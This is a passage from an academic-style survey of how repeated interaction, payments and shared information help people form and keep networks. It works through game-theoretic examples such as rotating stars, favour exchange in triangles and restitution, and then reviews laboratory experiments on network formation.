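A leaf has no reason to break this arrangement, because it would lose 0.65 at once. The player whose turn it is to be the centre is the one who may refuse. Its best way of doing so is to drop all four links and get 0 instead of −0.4. If that ends all linking for good, the player serves as long as

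−0.4 + 0.65(β + β² + β³ + β⁴) ≥ 0

The sequence repeats after these five periods, so if one round is worth at least zero, all the later rounds are too. The condition holds if β is at least about 0.39.

How the players organise the turns affects how patient they must be:

| Arrangement | Average payoff per player | Lowest β |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0.3 | 0.11 |
| Star, with a new centre each period in a fixed order | 0.44 | 0.39 |
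| Star, with the centre drawn by lot each period | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Star, with each centre serving ten periods in a row | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Star with the same centre for ever | 0.44 | None is high enough |

A lottery requires more patience than a fixed order because a player who has just served as the centre may have to serve again immediately. Long turns require much more patience because the centre has to wait ten periods before its situation improves.

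These results depend on every player seeing when a link is missing. Suppose players 1 to 5 form a circle in that order and player 1 drops player 2. The circle becomes a line with players 1 and 2 at its ends. Both gain 0.0375, so player 2 has no reason to object. Even if player 2 refused to link with player 1 ever again, player 1 would keep its 0.3375. Player 4, in the middle of the line, still gets 0.3 and could not tell from its own payoff that a link was missing. The threat works only if players 3, 4 and 5 also stop linking.

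The rotating star also depends on free rebuilding, since each change of centre replaces three of the four links. If each new link cost each end an extra 0.12 to set up, the players would spend 0.72 more per period. The star is worth only 0.7 more than the circle, so they would do better to stay in the circle.

### Promises without contracts

Repetition can also enforce payments that no court would enforce. Suppose the same player is always the centre of the star, and each leaf has promised to pay it an amount t at the end of every period. A leaf that breaks its promise keeps the full 0.65 once, and the centre then drops it. The leaf pays if (0.65 − t)/(1 − β) is at least 0.65, so if

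β ≥ t/0.65

A payment of 0.21 divides the star's value equally and requires β to be at least 0.32. This arrangement requires less observation than the circle. The centre notices a missed payment at once and gains 0.1 by dropping a leaf that does not pay, so nobody else has to respond.

Galeotti and Meléndez-Jiménez (2004), in *Exploitation and Cooperation in Networks*, reached a similar conclusion about stars. In their model, players form links once and keep the same partners forever. In every period, the two players on each link decide how much to contribute to its upkeep and whether to pass on information. Information loses no value as it travels, so a line is as efficient as a star.

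When it is efficient for one end to bear the whole cost of a link, a star sustains this arrangement for the widest range of discount factors. The leaves bear the cost. The centre deals with everyone directly, so it detects any cheating and can cut the cheat off from all information. When it is efficient for both ends to contribute, a line works best because it spreads the links as evenly as possible.

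The leaves must be more patient when the centre takes more. In the five-player example, a leaf that bore the whole cost of its link would pay 1.2 instead of 0.6, which is equivalent to paying the centre 0.6. The leaf would be left with 0.05 per period and would keep its promise only if β were at least 0.92.

### Which networks patient players can sustain

Song and van der Schaar proved a general result for a process like Watts's, in which one random pair at a time can add a link and any player can cut links in any period. The players aim for a particular network and add each of its links when that pair meets. If someone fails to form one of these links, or two players form a link outside the network, everyone cuts all links for K periods, then starts again.

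By the theorem, if every player's one-period payoff in the target network is strictly positive, there is some K for which this plan is an equilibrium among sufficiently patient players. The players then reach the target from any starting network. Conversely, no equilibrium can settle on a network that gives some player a negative payoff, because that player could cut all its links and get zero for ever. The theorem does not cover the case where some player's payoff is exactly zero.

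The circle meets the condition, since everyone gets 0.3, and so does the line of five, where the lowest payoff is 0.175. The star with a fixed centre does not, because with five players and δ = 0.5 the centre gets 4(0.5 − c), which is positive only if c is below 0.5. For link costs between 0.25 and 0.5, patient players can therefore reach the efficient star regardless of who meets first. Above 0.5, a fixed centre still needs payments. The theorem covers only networks that stop changing, so it does not apply to the rotating star.

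Forming a network takes much longer in this process than in the repeated naming game. Five particular pairs out of ten must meet to form the circle, which takes about 23 periods on average, and the first two players to link lose 0.1 in every period until a third joins them. A β of 1/9 is high enough to maintain a circle but far too low to build one this way.

In an example from Dutta and colleagues, three players cannot reach the complete network however patient they are. Linked players lose their payoff of 1 when they add the second link and regain it only with the third. The example is consistent with the theorem because its players can remember less. They respond only to the current network and the active pair, and a refusal leaves the network unchanged, so nobody can punish it.

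Suppose instead that a refusal leads to the empty network for ever. A player who refuses the second link gets 1 once. A player who accepts it gets 0 until the last pair meets, which has a chance of 1/3 in each period, and 1 per period from then on. Accepting is at least as good if

β / ((1 − β)(3 − 2β)) ≥ 1

which holds once β is about 0.63. Song and van der Schaar use temporary punishments and a payoff of 2 instead of 1 for each player in a single link. They calculate that a β above 0.97 and punishments of at least 60 periods are enough in that case.

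The players need only a public signal that shows whether they are in a period of cooperation or punishment. They do not need to know who broke the plan or when. Song and van der Schaar compare this signal to a newspaper or a website that reports misconduct. They also extend the theorem to players who learn how valuable others are as contacts by linking with them. This version typically requires players to be more patient.

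If players occasionally make mistakes, the network sometimes breaks up, but patient players rebuild it, so it is in place most of the time. The plan can also withstand groups that consider leaving to form their own network, as long as no group could make one of its members better off this way without making another worse off. The circle meets this condition because no group among the five players could give all its members at least 0.3 and one of them more.

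### Favours between two players and among three

Repetition can also address the fourth reason for an empty network, the fear that a partner will accept help and give none in return.

Suppose that in each period player A needs a favour from player B with probability p, and B needs one from A with the same probability. A favour costs the giver k and is worth v to the receiver, where v is greater than k. If both always help, the link gives each of them p(v − k) per period on average. When A asks for a favour, B can save k by refusing, but A will then end the link. B loses everything that the link would have brought from the next period on, so B helps only if

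k ≤ βp(v − k)/(1 − β)

With v = 2, k = 1, p = 0.1 and β = 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.9 × 0.1 × 1/0.1 = 0.9. This is less than the favour's cost of 1, so B refuses. Both players would gain from exchanging favours for ever, but they need favours too rarely for the threat of losing one link to sustain the exchange.

Suppose player C joins and all three players are linked. If a player who refuses one favour loses both links, refusing loses them 1.8, which is more than the 1 they gain by it, so everyone helps. Helping requires a β of at least 10/11 (about 0.91) in a pair, but only 5/6 (about 0.83) in a triangle.

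After refusing A, B also loses the link with C, even if C does not take A's side. Once the link A–B has gone, B has only one link left. Losing it would reduce B's payoff by only 0.9, so B will refuse C's next request as well. A is in the same position. C can foresee this and has no reason to do favours for either of them, so the remaining two links also fail.

In *Social Capital and Social Quilts*, Jackson, Rodríguez and Tan (2012) identify which networks can sustain favours in this way. They assume that after a refusal, players will keep any set of links that can still sustain itself. A threat to abandon such links would not be credible, because the players would agree not to carry it out. They call networks that can sustain favours under this assumption renegotiation-proof.

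With the numbers above, a circle of any size passes, because a refusal turns it into a line, which then unravels from its ends. But one refusal in a circle of a hundred people would destroy all hundred links, including those between people who had never met the one who refused. Jackson and colleagues therefore also look for networks in which the damage reaches only the person who refused and their direct partners.

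When losing two links is enough of a threat, the networks with this property are called social quilts. They consist of triangles that may share players but do not form any larger loop. If two triangles share player C and someone in the first refuses a favour, the first triangle collapses. The second survives because each of its players, including C, still has two links within it. If needs arose half as often, with p = 0.05, a link would be worth only 0.45 and players would need three links at stake. The building blocks would then be groups of four players who are all linked to each other.

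Every link in such a network is supported, meaning that the two people it joins have a friend in common. A star has no supported links, and each person outside the centre has only one link to lose. A star connects people who want information with as few links as possible, but it is among the worst networks for getting them to help one another. Jackson (2017), in *A Typology of Social Capital and Associated Network Measures*, therefore treats favour capital and information capital as separate advantages a person can get from a network.

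Jackson and colleagues examined the exchange of favours in 75 villages in rural India and found high levels of support. Support differs from clustering, a more common measure, which is the share of pairs of a person's friends who are friends with each other. Someone who belongs to three separate triangles has six friends, who form 15 pairs, but only three of those pairs are linked. That person's clustering is 0.2, although all six of their links to friends are supported. According to *The Local Approach to Causal Inference under Network Interference* (2021), Jackson and colleagues took the combination of high support and low clustering in real networks as evidence for their theory.

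The combination fits the theory, but it does not show that people keep their promises because of common friends, since triangles also form when people meet through friends. The claim that a mistake does less harm in a quilt has less support. *Cooperation and Cognition in Social Networks* (Gallo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested it in a laboratory and found that participants deleted links just as often in quilts as in other renegotiation-proof networks.

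Friendships can secure loans in the same way that they secure favours. *Trust and Social Collateral* (2008) defines the trust between two people as the most that one could borrow from the other, given the friendships the borrower would lose by not repaying. Both direct and indirect friendships count. In data from Peru, this measure predicted who borrowed informally from whom.

### When misconduct is hard to see

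In many networks, people see only what their own partners do. *Efficiency in repeated games with local interaction and uncertain local monitoring* (Nava and Piccione, 2014) studies players who know their neighbours but not the rest of the network. Each player must also treat all neighbours alike, as a shop does when it competes with several others but sets one price. Two neighbours who cooperate get 1 each. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 1 + g and the other gets −l. If both cheat, each gets 0.

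These limits make punishment harder, because a player who punishes a cheat also harms innocent neighbours. Suppose players 1, 2 and 3 form a line and player 1 cheats. Player 2 retaliates in the next period but has to cheat player 3 too. Player 3 doesn't know about the original offence and retaliates against player 2 one period later. In a network with loops, retaliation could travel around a loop and reach the first offender from the other side.

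Nava and Piccione showed that sufficiently patient players can nevertheless cooperate in every period. Their strategies limit how long players retaliate, and work whatever the players believe about distant parts of the network, as long as those beliefs rule nothing out. With players who care only about the long run, retaliation continues until both neighbours have cheated equally often. In the line, this would happen after three periods, when each player had cheated once. Player 1 would gain g by cheating in the first period, then lose 1 + l in the second by cooperating while player 2 retaliated. Player 1 gains nothing overall by cheating if g is at most β(1 + l). When mutual cooperation is efficient, g is below 1 + l, so sufficiently patient players meet this condition.

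This network is fixed, however, and nobody can leave it. In a large online market, a cheat can find new partners or return under a new name. In *Cooperation in Anonymous Dynamic Social Networks*, Lucier, Rogers and Immorlica (2013) study a very large population in which new partners know nothing about each other's past. The only possible punishment is to cut the link. Each player can start a fixed number of links with strangers and can also accept links that strangers start. When a link ends, the player who started it can look for a replacement in the next period.

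The payoffs have the same form as before. Cheating a cooperative partner brings 1 + a instead of 1, and the victim gets −b. If everyone else cooperates, a cheat loses all its partners every period but replaces the links it started, so it earns 1 + a on each. A cooperator keeps its partners and gradually collects links that others started. Over a long life, it collects about one of these for each link it started, so it earns about 2 per link started. Everyone can cooperate only if 1 + a is less than 2.

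For players with very long lives, Lucier and colleagues found four cases:

- If a is below 1, everyone can cooperate.
- If a is above 1 and b is below (1 + a)/a, cooperators and cheats can coexist, and a share (2 − b)/(1 + a − b) of the players cooperate.
- If a is above 1 and b is between (1 + a)/a and 1 + a, some players can still cooperate, but they must turn down part of the links that strangers offer them.
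- If a is above 1 and b is above 1 + a, nobody cooperates.

With a = 1.5 and b = 1, for example, two thirds of the players cooperate and one third cheat, and both types earn the same. Turning down links hurts everyone, but it hurts cheats more because they always need new partners.

Patience alone is enough to sustain cooperation in Nava and Piccione's fixed network, but not when players can replace their partners quickly. Losing partners is then a small punishment for cheating, even for someone who cares greatly about the future. Cooperation therefore depends on good relationships being slow to build.

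### Paying for information about others

Players may be willing to pay for information if punishment depends on it. In *Strategic Network Formation, Games on Networks, and Trust*, Raub, Frey and Buskens (2014) consider a seller who deals with two buyers in every round. Each buyer decides whether to buy, and the seller then delivers good quality or cheats by delivering bad quality. The seller gets P if the buyer does not buy, R for an honest sale and T for cheating, where T > R > P. Another round follows with a fixed probability, which plays the same role as β.

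Without contact between the buyers, a seller who cheats one of them loses only that buyer. If the buyers share information, the seller loses both. Honest trade is then possible in these cases:

| Contact between the buyers | Condition for honest trade |
|---|---|
| None | β ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) |
| They share information | β ≥ (T − R)/((T − P) + (R − P)) |

With P = 0, R = 1 and T = 3, honest trade requires β of at least 2/3 if the buyers have no contact and 1/2 if they do. If β is 0.6, honest trade is therefore possible only with an information network. The network is then worth up to 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5 to the seller, who makes two honest sales per round instead of none. If an honest purchase is worth 1 to each buyer, the network is worth up to 2.5 to each of them.

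Players therefore pay for such a network only when the trust problem is moderate, with β between 1/2 and 2/3. Above that range, the seller is honest even without the network, and below it, the seller would cheat even informed buyers.

Whether the network forms also depends on who pays for it. Suppose one buyer gains 1 from an honest purchase and the other only 0.2. The second buyer will contribute at most 0.5, so if the buyers must split the cost equally, they will not build a network that costs more than 1. The seller would pay up to 5 for it, because helping customers exchange complaints makes the seller's promise of good quality believable.

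When both buyers must contribute, neither can build the network alone, so it is an equilibrium for neither to offer anything, as in Myerson's game. The seller's payment also avoids this problem, because the seller can act without waiting for anyone else.

### Renegotiating the punishment

When a player cuts a link in the circle, the plan requires all five to give up 0.3 per period, either permanently or for a time. All of them, including the offender, would prefer to skip the punishment and return to the circle. If the players expect to forgive each other, the threat no longer deters them, and a player can collect the extra 0.0375 repeatedly. Song and van der Schaar's result on groups does not solve this problem, because it covers only groups smaller than the whole population.

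A shorter punishment reduces what the players gain from forgiveness, but they are still tempted to forgive. A better solution is a punishment that at least one player would object to cancelling, which the rotating star allows. If a centre who refuses to serve must serve in the next period instead, and the rotation waits until it does, refusing only postpones the same sequence of payoffs. The centre prefers to start at once if that sequence is worth more than zero to it, which again requires a β of about 0.39. After a refusal, the players still plan to form a star in every period. No network has a higher total payoff, so no other plan could make all five better off.

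Favours in a triangle provide another reply, because the other links collapse when people lose the incentive to keep them, not because anybody decides to punish. But this collapse also hurts innocent people. Miller and Tan (2018) explain how it can spread in a working draft, *Seeking Relationship Support*. When two partners both stop dealing with a cheat, each has less to lose, so they may start cheating each other. Miller and Tan also report a related result by Ali and Miller for networks in which people learn of misconduct only from their partners' reports. In these networks, permanently excluding cheats cannot sustain more cooperation than each pair could sustain alone, but temporarily excluding them can.

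Miller and Tan propose restitution instead. The cheat stays in the network and must act first whenever it meets a former victim, working hard enough to give the victim the same payoff as before. The victim then does just enough in return to make up for the cheat's effort. Innocent players lose nothing while the punishment lasts, so they have no reason to renegotiate it and no new temptation to cheat each other. Players need to know only their own links and what happens among their friends and friends' friends. But restitution improves on ordinary two-sided punishment only for links that belong to a triangle.

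### A known last period

Threats also stop working if everyone knows when the game will end. In the last period, nobody can be punished later, so the five players choose as they would in a single-period game and form no links. In the period before, they know that no links will form in the last period whatever they do, so they form none then either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, so the five players never form links, however many periods the game has.

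This argument depends on the one-period game having only one equilibrium outcome. If a link costs 0.55 instead of 0.6, both the empty network and the circle are equilibria of a single period, and each player gets 0.4 in the circle. The players can then sustain a star even if they meet only twice. They form a star in the first period, in which the centre gets −0.2, and a circle in the second. If the centre refuses to serve, they form no links in the second period. The centre serves if 0.4β is at least 0.2, which requires β to be at least 0.5. The star gives a total payoff of 2.6 in the first period, compared with 2 for the circle.

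Uncertainty about other players can also help. Raub and colleagues point out that buyers may trust a seller for many rounds before a known end if some sellers have no wish or no opportunity to cheat. Suppose a buyer meets a seller twice, gains 1 from an honest sale and loses 1 from a dishonest one, and believes there is a 0.6 probability that the seller is reliably honest. The buyer expects to gain 0.2 even if all sellers who are not reliably honest cheat.

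With the earlier payoffs, a dishonest seller who cheats immediately gets 3 and loses the second sale. One who first delivers good quality gets 1 now and 3 in the next round, which is at least as good if β is 2/3 or more. A dishonest seller therefore behaves well until the last round to protect its reputation.

### Too many equilibria

Repetition adds equilibria without removing the bad ones. The empty network remains an equilibrium in Song and van der Schaar's model no matter how patient the players are. In Lucier and colleagues' market, universal cheating is always a stable equilibrium.

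Many other outcomes lie between this worst case and the best one. Song and van der Schaar compare their theorem to the folk theorem, a classic result in game theory. Under the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any average payoffs that give everyone more than they could secure alone. Patient players in the five-player example may thus settle on a line worth 1.325, a circle worth 1.5 or a rotating star worth 2.2.

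Repetition can lead players to form fewer links as well as more. The four co-authors get 3 each when they work in two separate pairs, but two of them, one from each pair, could get 3.25 each by starting a joint project. If such a project led everyone to work with everyone from the next period on, each would then get only 7/3. The two would refrain if 3/(1 − β) were at least 3.25 + (7/3)β/(1 − β), which requires a β of at least 3/11, or about 0.27. This threat prevents the waste that occurs in a single period, but a similar threat could stop players from forming links that would benefit everyone.

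Song and van der Schaar describe the choice among equilibria as a "self-fulfilling prophecy" in which the players form the network they all have in mind. Their model does not explain how the players come to have the same network in mind. They could agree on one in advance, and repetition makes such agreements more useful. In a single period, at least one of the five players would break any agreement to form links. If the players expect to meet again and β is at least 0.39, they can agree on a rotating star, and no player will gain by breaking the agreement alone.

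The players may still disagree about the order in which they serve as centre. With β = 0.8, the first centre gets the equivalent of 0.34 per period and the last gets 0.52, so both prefer taking turns to the circle, which gives each player 0.3. With β = 0.5, the first centre gets only 0.11 and would prefer the circle. If the players draw lots for the order before they start, each has an expected payoff of 0.44 per period.

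## What laboratory experiments show

Theory often allows several equilibria without settling which one people will reach, so economists have paid volunteers to form networks in laboratories. In many of these experiments, as in Bala and Goyal's games, one participant can create a link alone and bears its whole cost. Such experiments can test whether people will pay for a first link at a loss and whether they will accept the position of centre. Testing whether two people manage to propose to each other requires experiments in which both must agree to a link.

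### Paying for a first link alone

In *It's all about connections*, Falk and Kosfeld (2003) had 160 students in Zurich form networks in groups of four. In each period, participants chose whom to link to and then saw the whole network. They earned 10 points for themselves and 10 for each person they were connected to, directly or through others, and paid a fixed cost for each link they created. Each group played five periods, and the researchers regrouped the participants twice.

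The experiment had five treatments with 32 participants each. In three, only the person who paid for a link benefited from it, and a link cost 5, 15 or 25 points. In the other two, both people connected by a link benefited from it, and a link cost 5 or 15 points.

Goeree, Riedl and Ule (2005), in *In search of stars*, ran a similar experiment with 234 participants in Amsterdam and California. Groups of six played 30 rounds. A link cost its creator 24 points, and both of the players it connected benefited. A direct contact was worth 16 points, a contact two steps away 12, and one three steps away 9. These values come close to a connections model with δ = 0.75, except that only one player pays for each link. In some groups, one player was worth twice as much to the others, who did not always know which player it was.

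In five of the games, the empty network is a strict equilibrium although a better network exists:

| Game | Change in payoff for the creator of a first link | Payoff with no links | Average payoff in the best network | Networks with no links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falk and Kosfeld, one end benefits, cost 15 | −5 | 10 | 25 | None |
| Falk and Kosfeld, one end benefits, cost 25 | −15 | 10 | 15 | About 10% |
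| Falk and Kosfeld, both ends benefit, cost 15 | −5 | 10 | 28.75 | None |
| Goeree and colleagues, identical players | −8 | 0 | 46.7 | None |
| Goeree and colleagues, one high-value player, identity hidden | −4.8 on average, or −8 for the high-value player | 0 | 60 | None |

Groups occasionally got stuck without links in only one of these games. This exception fits the earlier reasoning about costly proposals. Suppose a participant thinks a possible partner is connected either to everyone else or to nobody. At a cost of 15, linking gains 15 points in the first case and loses 5 in the second, so it is worthwhile if the probability of the first case is at least one quarter. At a cost of 25, linking gains only 5 points or loses 15, so the probability must be at least three quarters. Even at that cost, groups that reached an equilibrium formed a circle five times as often as an empty network.

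Callander and Plott (2002), in *Principles of Network Development and Evolution*, studied 12 groups of six at the California Institute of Technology. Each participant held a piece of information worth 20 or 25 cents to anyone who received it. A link usually cost 15 cents and carried information only to the person who paid for it. No group ever chose the empty network, but this is weak evidence because even a first link was worth more than it cost.

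The experiment is more informative about how groups settle on a network. In five groups, everyone chose links at the same time, and two of these groups settled, keeping the same network for three rounds. In the other seven, participants could revise their links for two minutes while watching what the others did, and six groups settled. Of the eight groups that settled, seven first settled on a circle, the best network, and one on a less efficient equilibrium. Visible revisions may not be the only reason for the difference in how many groups settled, since the groups that could revise also received more for each piece of information and paid 5 cents for every change.

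Some participants kept choosing their part of a circle when another choice would have earned them more immediately. Callander and Plott interpret this as an attempt to teach the others which network to form. If so, people may also accept a loss on a first link to teach others, without being sure that anyone will follow.

A group can form many links and still perform poorly. In *Behavioral Experiments on a Network Formation Game*, Kearns, Judd and Vorobeychik asked 36 participants to build a network with costly links and use it to solve a coordination task for money. The participants built networks that made the task difficult, and they did worse than participants in the researchers' earlier experiments.

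### Who will be the centre

Participants had much more trouble forming stars than forming first links. In Falk and Kosfeld's treatment with two-way benefits and a link cost of 5 points, a star whose centre pays for all three links is a strict equilibrium. The centre gets 25 points and each leaf gets 40. Unlike the centre in the five-player example, this centre gains from every link, because each costs 5 points and brings 10. Yet no group formed this star in 120 attempts.

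One possible reason is that identical players cannot tell who should be the centre. But groups also had trouble staying in equilibrium once they had found one. When both ends benefited from a link, groups in equilibrium were still in equilibrium the next period only 42% of the time when a link cost 5, and 11% when it cost 15. When only the payer benefited, they remained in equilibrium between 82% and 100% of the time, and the usual network was a circle, in which everyone earned the same.

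Falk and Kosfeld attribute the difference to a dislike of unequal payoffs. Participants were more likely to change their links after a period in which their payoffs differed more from those of others, even when the researchers controlled for whether their previous choice had been the most profitable. In the five-player example, people with such preferences might refuse a payment that only just stops the centre from losing money but accept one that divides the gains equally.

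Goeree and colleagues' results complicate this explanation. Their seven groups of identical players produced 210 networks, none of which was an equilibrium, and only two of the 35 networks in the last five rounds were stars. In the groups with a high-value player, who was worth 32 points as a direct contact instead of 16, stars became common:

| Group | Stars in the last five rounds |
|---|---|
| Identical players | 2 of 35 |
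| One high-value player, known to all | 15 of 20 |
| One high-value player, identity hidden | 25 of 30 |
| One player with low link costs, known to all | 5 of 30 |
| One player with low link costs, identity hidden | 8 of 30 |

In every star in the second and third rows, the high-value player was the centre and the leaves paid for the links. The centre got 80 points and each leaf 56, so participants accepted some inequality. Once the others knew who the high-value player was, a first link to that player no longer brought a loss, because it cost 24 points and was worth at least 32. That player was also an obvious choice for the centre, although stars around other players would have been equilibria too. Even so, the groups needed practice, as only 8 of the 50 networks in the first five rounds of these two treatments were stars.

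A player with low link costs helped much less. This player paid 7 points for a link instead of 24, so the best network was a star with this player at the centre, creating all five links and gaining 9 points from each. But a leaf that lost its link would lose 64 points and could restore the link for 24. Goeree and colleagues suggest that the centre may therefore drop links in the hope that the leaves will pay to replace them. A similar dispute over who pays could arise in the five-player star, where the leaves also have more to lose than the centre.

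Falk and Kosfeld suggest making a star acceptable by compensating the centre or by taking turns. Their example of turn-taking comes from anthropologists' accounts of the Maring people of New Guinea. One clan holds a large, costly feast for its neighbours, who use the occasion to trade, exchange news and arrange marriages. The guests must later hold feasts of their own, so each clan becomes the centre in turn. The rotating star described earlier works the same way, although Falk and Kosfeld did not test it in their laboratory.

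### When both players must agree

*Myopic or Farsighted?* (Kirchsteiger, Mantovani and colleagues, 2011) most directly tests whether players form a first link when both must consent. Groups of four started with no links. The computer repeatedly chose a pair at random, and the two participants decided whether to form a link or, if they already had one, keep it. The process ended when everyone was satisfied with the network. The researchers chose payoffs so that players who looked only at the next network would never form a link, while players who looked further ahead would keep linking until every pair was linked.

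More than 70% of the participants behaved as if they were looking ahead, and only 8% consistently behaved as if they were not. Once participants had experience with the game, about 70% of the groups reached the complete network. Most groups therefore overcame the obstacle that prevents Watts's process from starting.

Kirchsteiger and colleagues reached a more cautious conclusion in later versions of the study. In *Limited farsightedness in network formation* (2016), they found that a network that is stable for perfectly farsighted players may fail to form if players who look only a few steps ahead would leave it. Which stable network emerged depended on how much foresight it required, not on how efficient it was. In a 2013 version, they estimated that the typical participant looked about two steps ahead, which would be just enough for the three traders but not for the five players.

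In the 2016 experiment, participants' earnings depended only on the final network. Later links could therefore erase a loss shown on screen after the first link, as in the definition of a farsighted improving path. People might be less willing to link if they lost real money until others joined.

Teteryatnikova and Tremewan (2019), in *Myopic and farsighted stability in network formation games*, paid participants for every second that a network lasted. They had 144 participants in Vienna play in groups of three, for 20 rounds of 30 seconds each, with new groups in every round. A participant proposed a link by clicking on another player. The link formed once both had clicked, and either could end it at any time. Half of the participants played a game with these payoffs per second:

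| Links | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| One | 30 for each linked player, 6 for the other |
| Two | 32 for the middle player, 17 for each end player |
| Three | 22 each |

A player with one link gains 2 by adding another. But that player's two partners then gain 5 each by linking with each other, which leaves the first player with 22 instead of 30. A player who foresees this refuses the second link. Players need no such foresight to keep the complete network, because cutting a link immediately lowers their payoff.

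The complete network survived from one second to the next 92% of the time, and a single link 68% of the time. In the other half of the sessions, the researchers changed only the payoffs with two links, so that a linked player no longer gained by adding another, and a single link survived 89% of the time. Participants passed up the immediate gain from a second link most of the time, but they kept a single link much more reliably when a second offered no immediate gain.

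Groups may have differed widely in ways the average does not show. If each single link in the first game had a 68% chance of surviving each second, fewer than one in 200 would last for 15 payments, but about one in 25 did. This suggests that some groups understood the danger of a second link while many others did not. The gap between networks that required foresight and those that did not narrowed as participants gained experience.

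Here foresight keeps players from adding a link, so the result is little evidence of whether they will accept a loss to start a network. Teteryatnikova and Tremewan describe an experiment by Van Dolder and Buskens that comes closer to testing this. Participants received payments at regular intervals, and groups often left one pairwise stable network for a more efficient one. Leaving a pairwise stable network requires someone to make a change that brings no immediate gain.

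The Vienna experiment also bears on the simplest failure, in which nobody proposes a link because nobody else does. A quarter of the rounds began with no links, but the empty network, which paid very little, lasted for less than 1.3 payments on average. This supports Jackson's view that an empty network is an unnatural outcome when any link would benefit both players it connects. But the participants could see each other's proposals and withdraw their own at no cost. They might have done worse if they had had to choose at the same time, or pay for proposals that nobody returned.

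Teteryatnikova and Tremewan's results on fairness differ from Falk and Kosfeld's. Networks with a single link gave two players 30 points and the third only 6, yet they were the most durable in the second game. They also found no sign that equal payoffs made the complete network more durable. The need for consent may explain the difference. In Zurich, a participant who paid for links and earned less than the others could stop paying. In Vienna, the player with 6 points could not change the network without another player's consent, and the other two had no reason to give it.

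Pantz and Ziegelmeyer ran an experiment on research partnerships between competing firms, where consent also matters. Kirchsteiger and colleagues report that the results generally supported pairwise stability. But participants behaved very differently when they had to compete in the market after forming their links than when the researchers told them what they would earn in each network. The three research firms' payoffs assume that every firm chooses its most profitable output, so a table of payoffs may be a poor guide to the links that real competitors form.

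### Offers of payment

The evidence on payments is thinner. In *Link bidding in laboratory networks*, Deck and Johnson (2004) compared three procedures for forming links, each based on a theoretical model. In favourable conditions, groups achieved 85% of the possible gains under all three procedures. In conditions designed as a stress test, none produced any positive surplus.

The groups in the stress test did no better than an empty network. Their total of zero or less could mean that they failed to form links or that they formed links that cost more than they were worth. The result shows that a procedure can work well where links are easy to form and fail where players most need help. This agrees with the theory, in which direct payments do not always rule out the empty network.

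The way people make offers may matter as much as their ability to make them. Comola and Fafchamps (2021), in *Experimental Evidence on Semi-structured Bargaining with Private Information*, studied a market in which traders did not know how much others valued the goods. Letting everyone bargain freely at the same time doubled the share of deals compared with a sealed-bid auction, because participants raised their bids gradually, revealing what they were willing to pay.

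This experiment concerned goods rather than links, and a sale does not shorten anyone else's path to a third person, so the result cannot show whether payments deal with externalities. It does give more support to Bloch and Jackson's assumption that two players can discuss their link than to a game in which each names an amount once. Callander and Plott's groups also settled more often when participants could see and revise their choices, although they did not negotiate payments.

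### Choosing and dropping partners

*Dynamic social networks promote cooperation in experiments with humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011) tested whether people cooperate more when they can choose their partners, using 785 participants recruited online. In each round, a participant could pay 50 points per neighbour to give each one 100 points, or pay nothing. As in Nava and Piccione's model, participants had to treat all their neighbours alike.

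Cooperation declined over time when the network was fixed, when the researchers reshuffled it at random, and when participants could change their links only occasionally. It remained high when they could change their links often. Participants tended to drop partners who had not cooperated and link to people who had, so those who behaved selfishly had fewer partners later.

These participants knew how a possible new partner had behaved in the previous round, unlike the strangers in Lucier and colleagues' market. Without this information, changing partners often might not have helped.

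The experiment is evidence that people will carry out a threat to drop a partner who gives nothing in return. The same threat keeps the leaves paying in a star with promised payments. The experiment does not test the harsher threat that sustains the circle, which requires players who have lost nothing to give up profitable links. Rand and colleagues also did not test whether cooperation helps people form a first link, since each group began with a network in place and links themselves cost nothing.

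### Remedies without a direct test

In these experiments, the researchers did not test several remedies: payments that depend on the whole network, payments for not linking, a temporary subsidy for the first link, and private recommendations from an outside device. They also did not compare rules for dividing a network's value or ask a group to rotate its centre. Goeree and colleagues prevented participants from talking, as did Callander and Plott, so their results cannot show whether a group that agreed on a network beforehand would keep to it.

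The five-player example could be used to test several of these remedies. Five participants would start with no links, and both players would have to agree to a link and each pay 60 cents for it in every round. One set of groups could play without payments between players, a second could bargain over payments on their own links, and a third could do the same with a subsidy of slightly more than 20 cents for the first link. If the theory is right, the first set should end up without links when the game is not repeated. The second may also form none, because the payments do not cover the first pair's loss. The third should form a network that survives after the subsidy ends.
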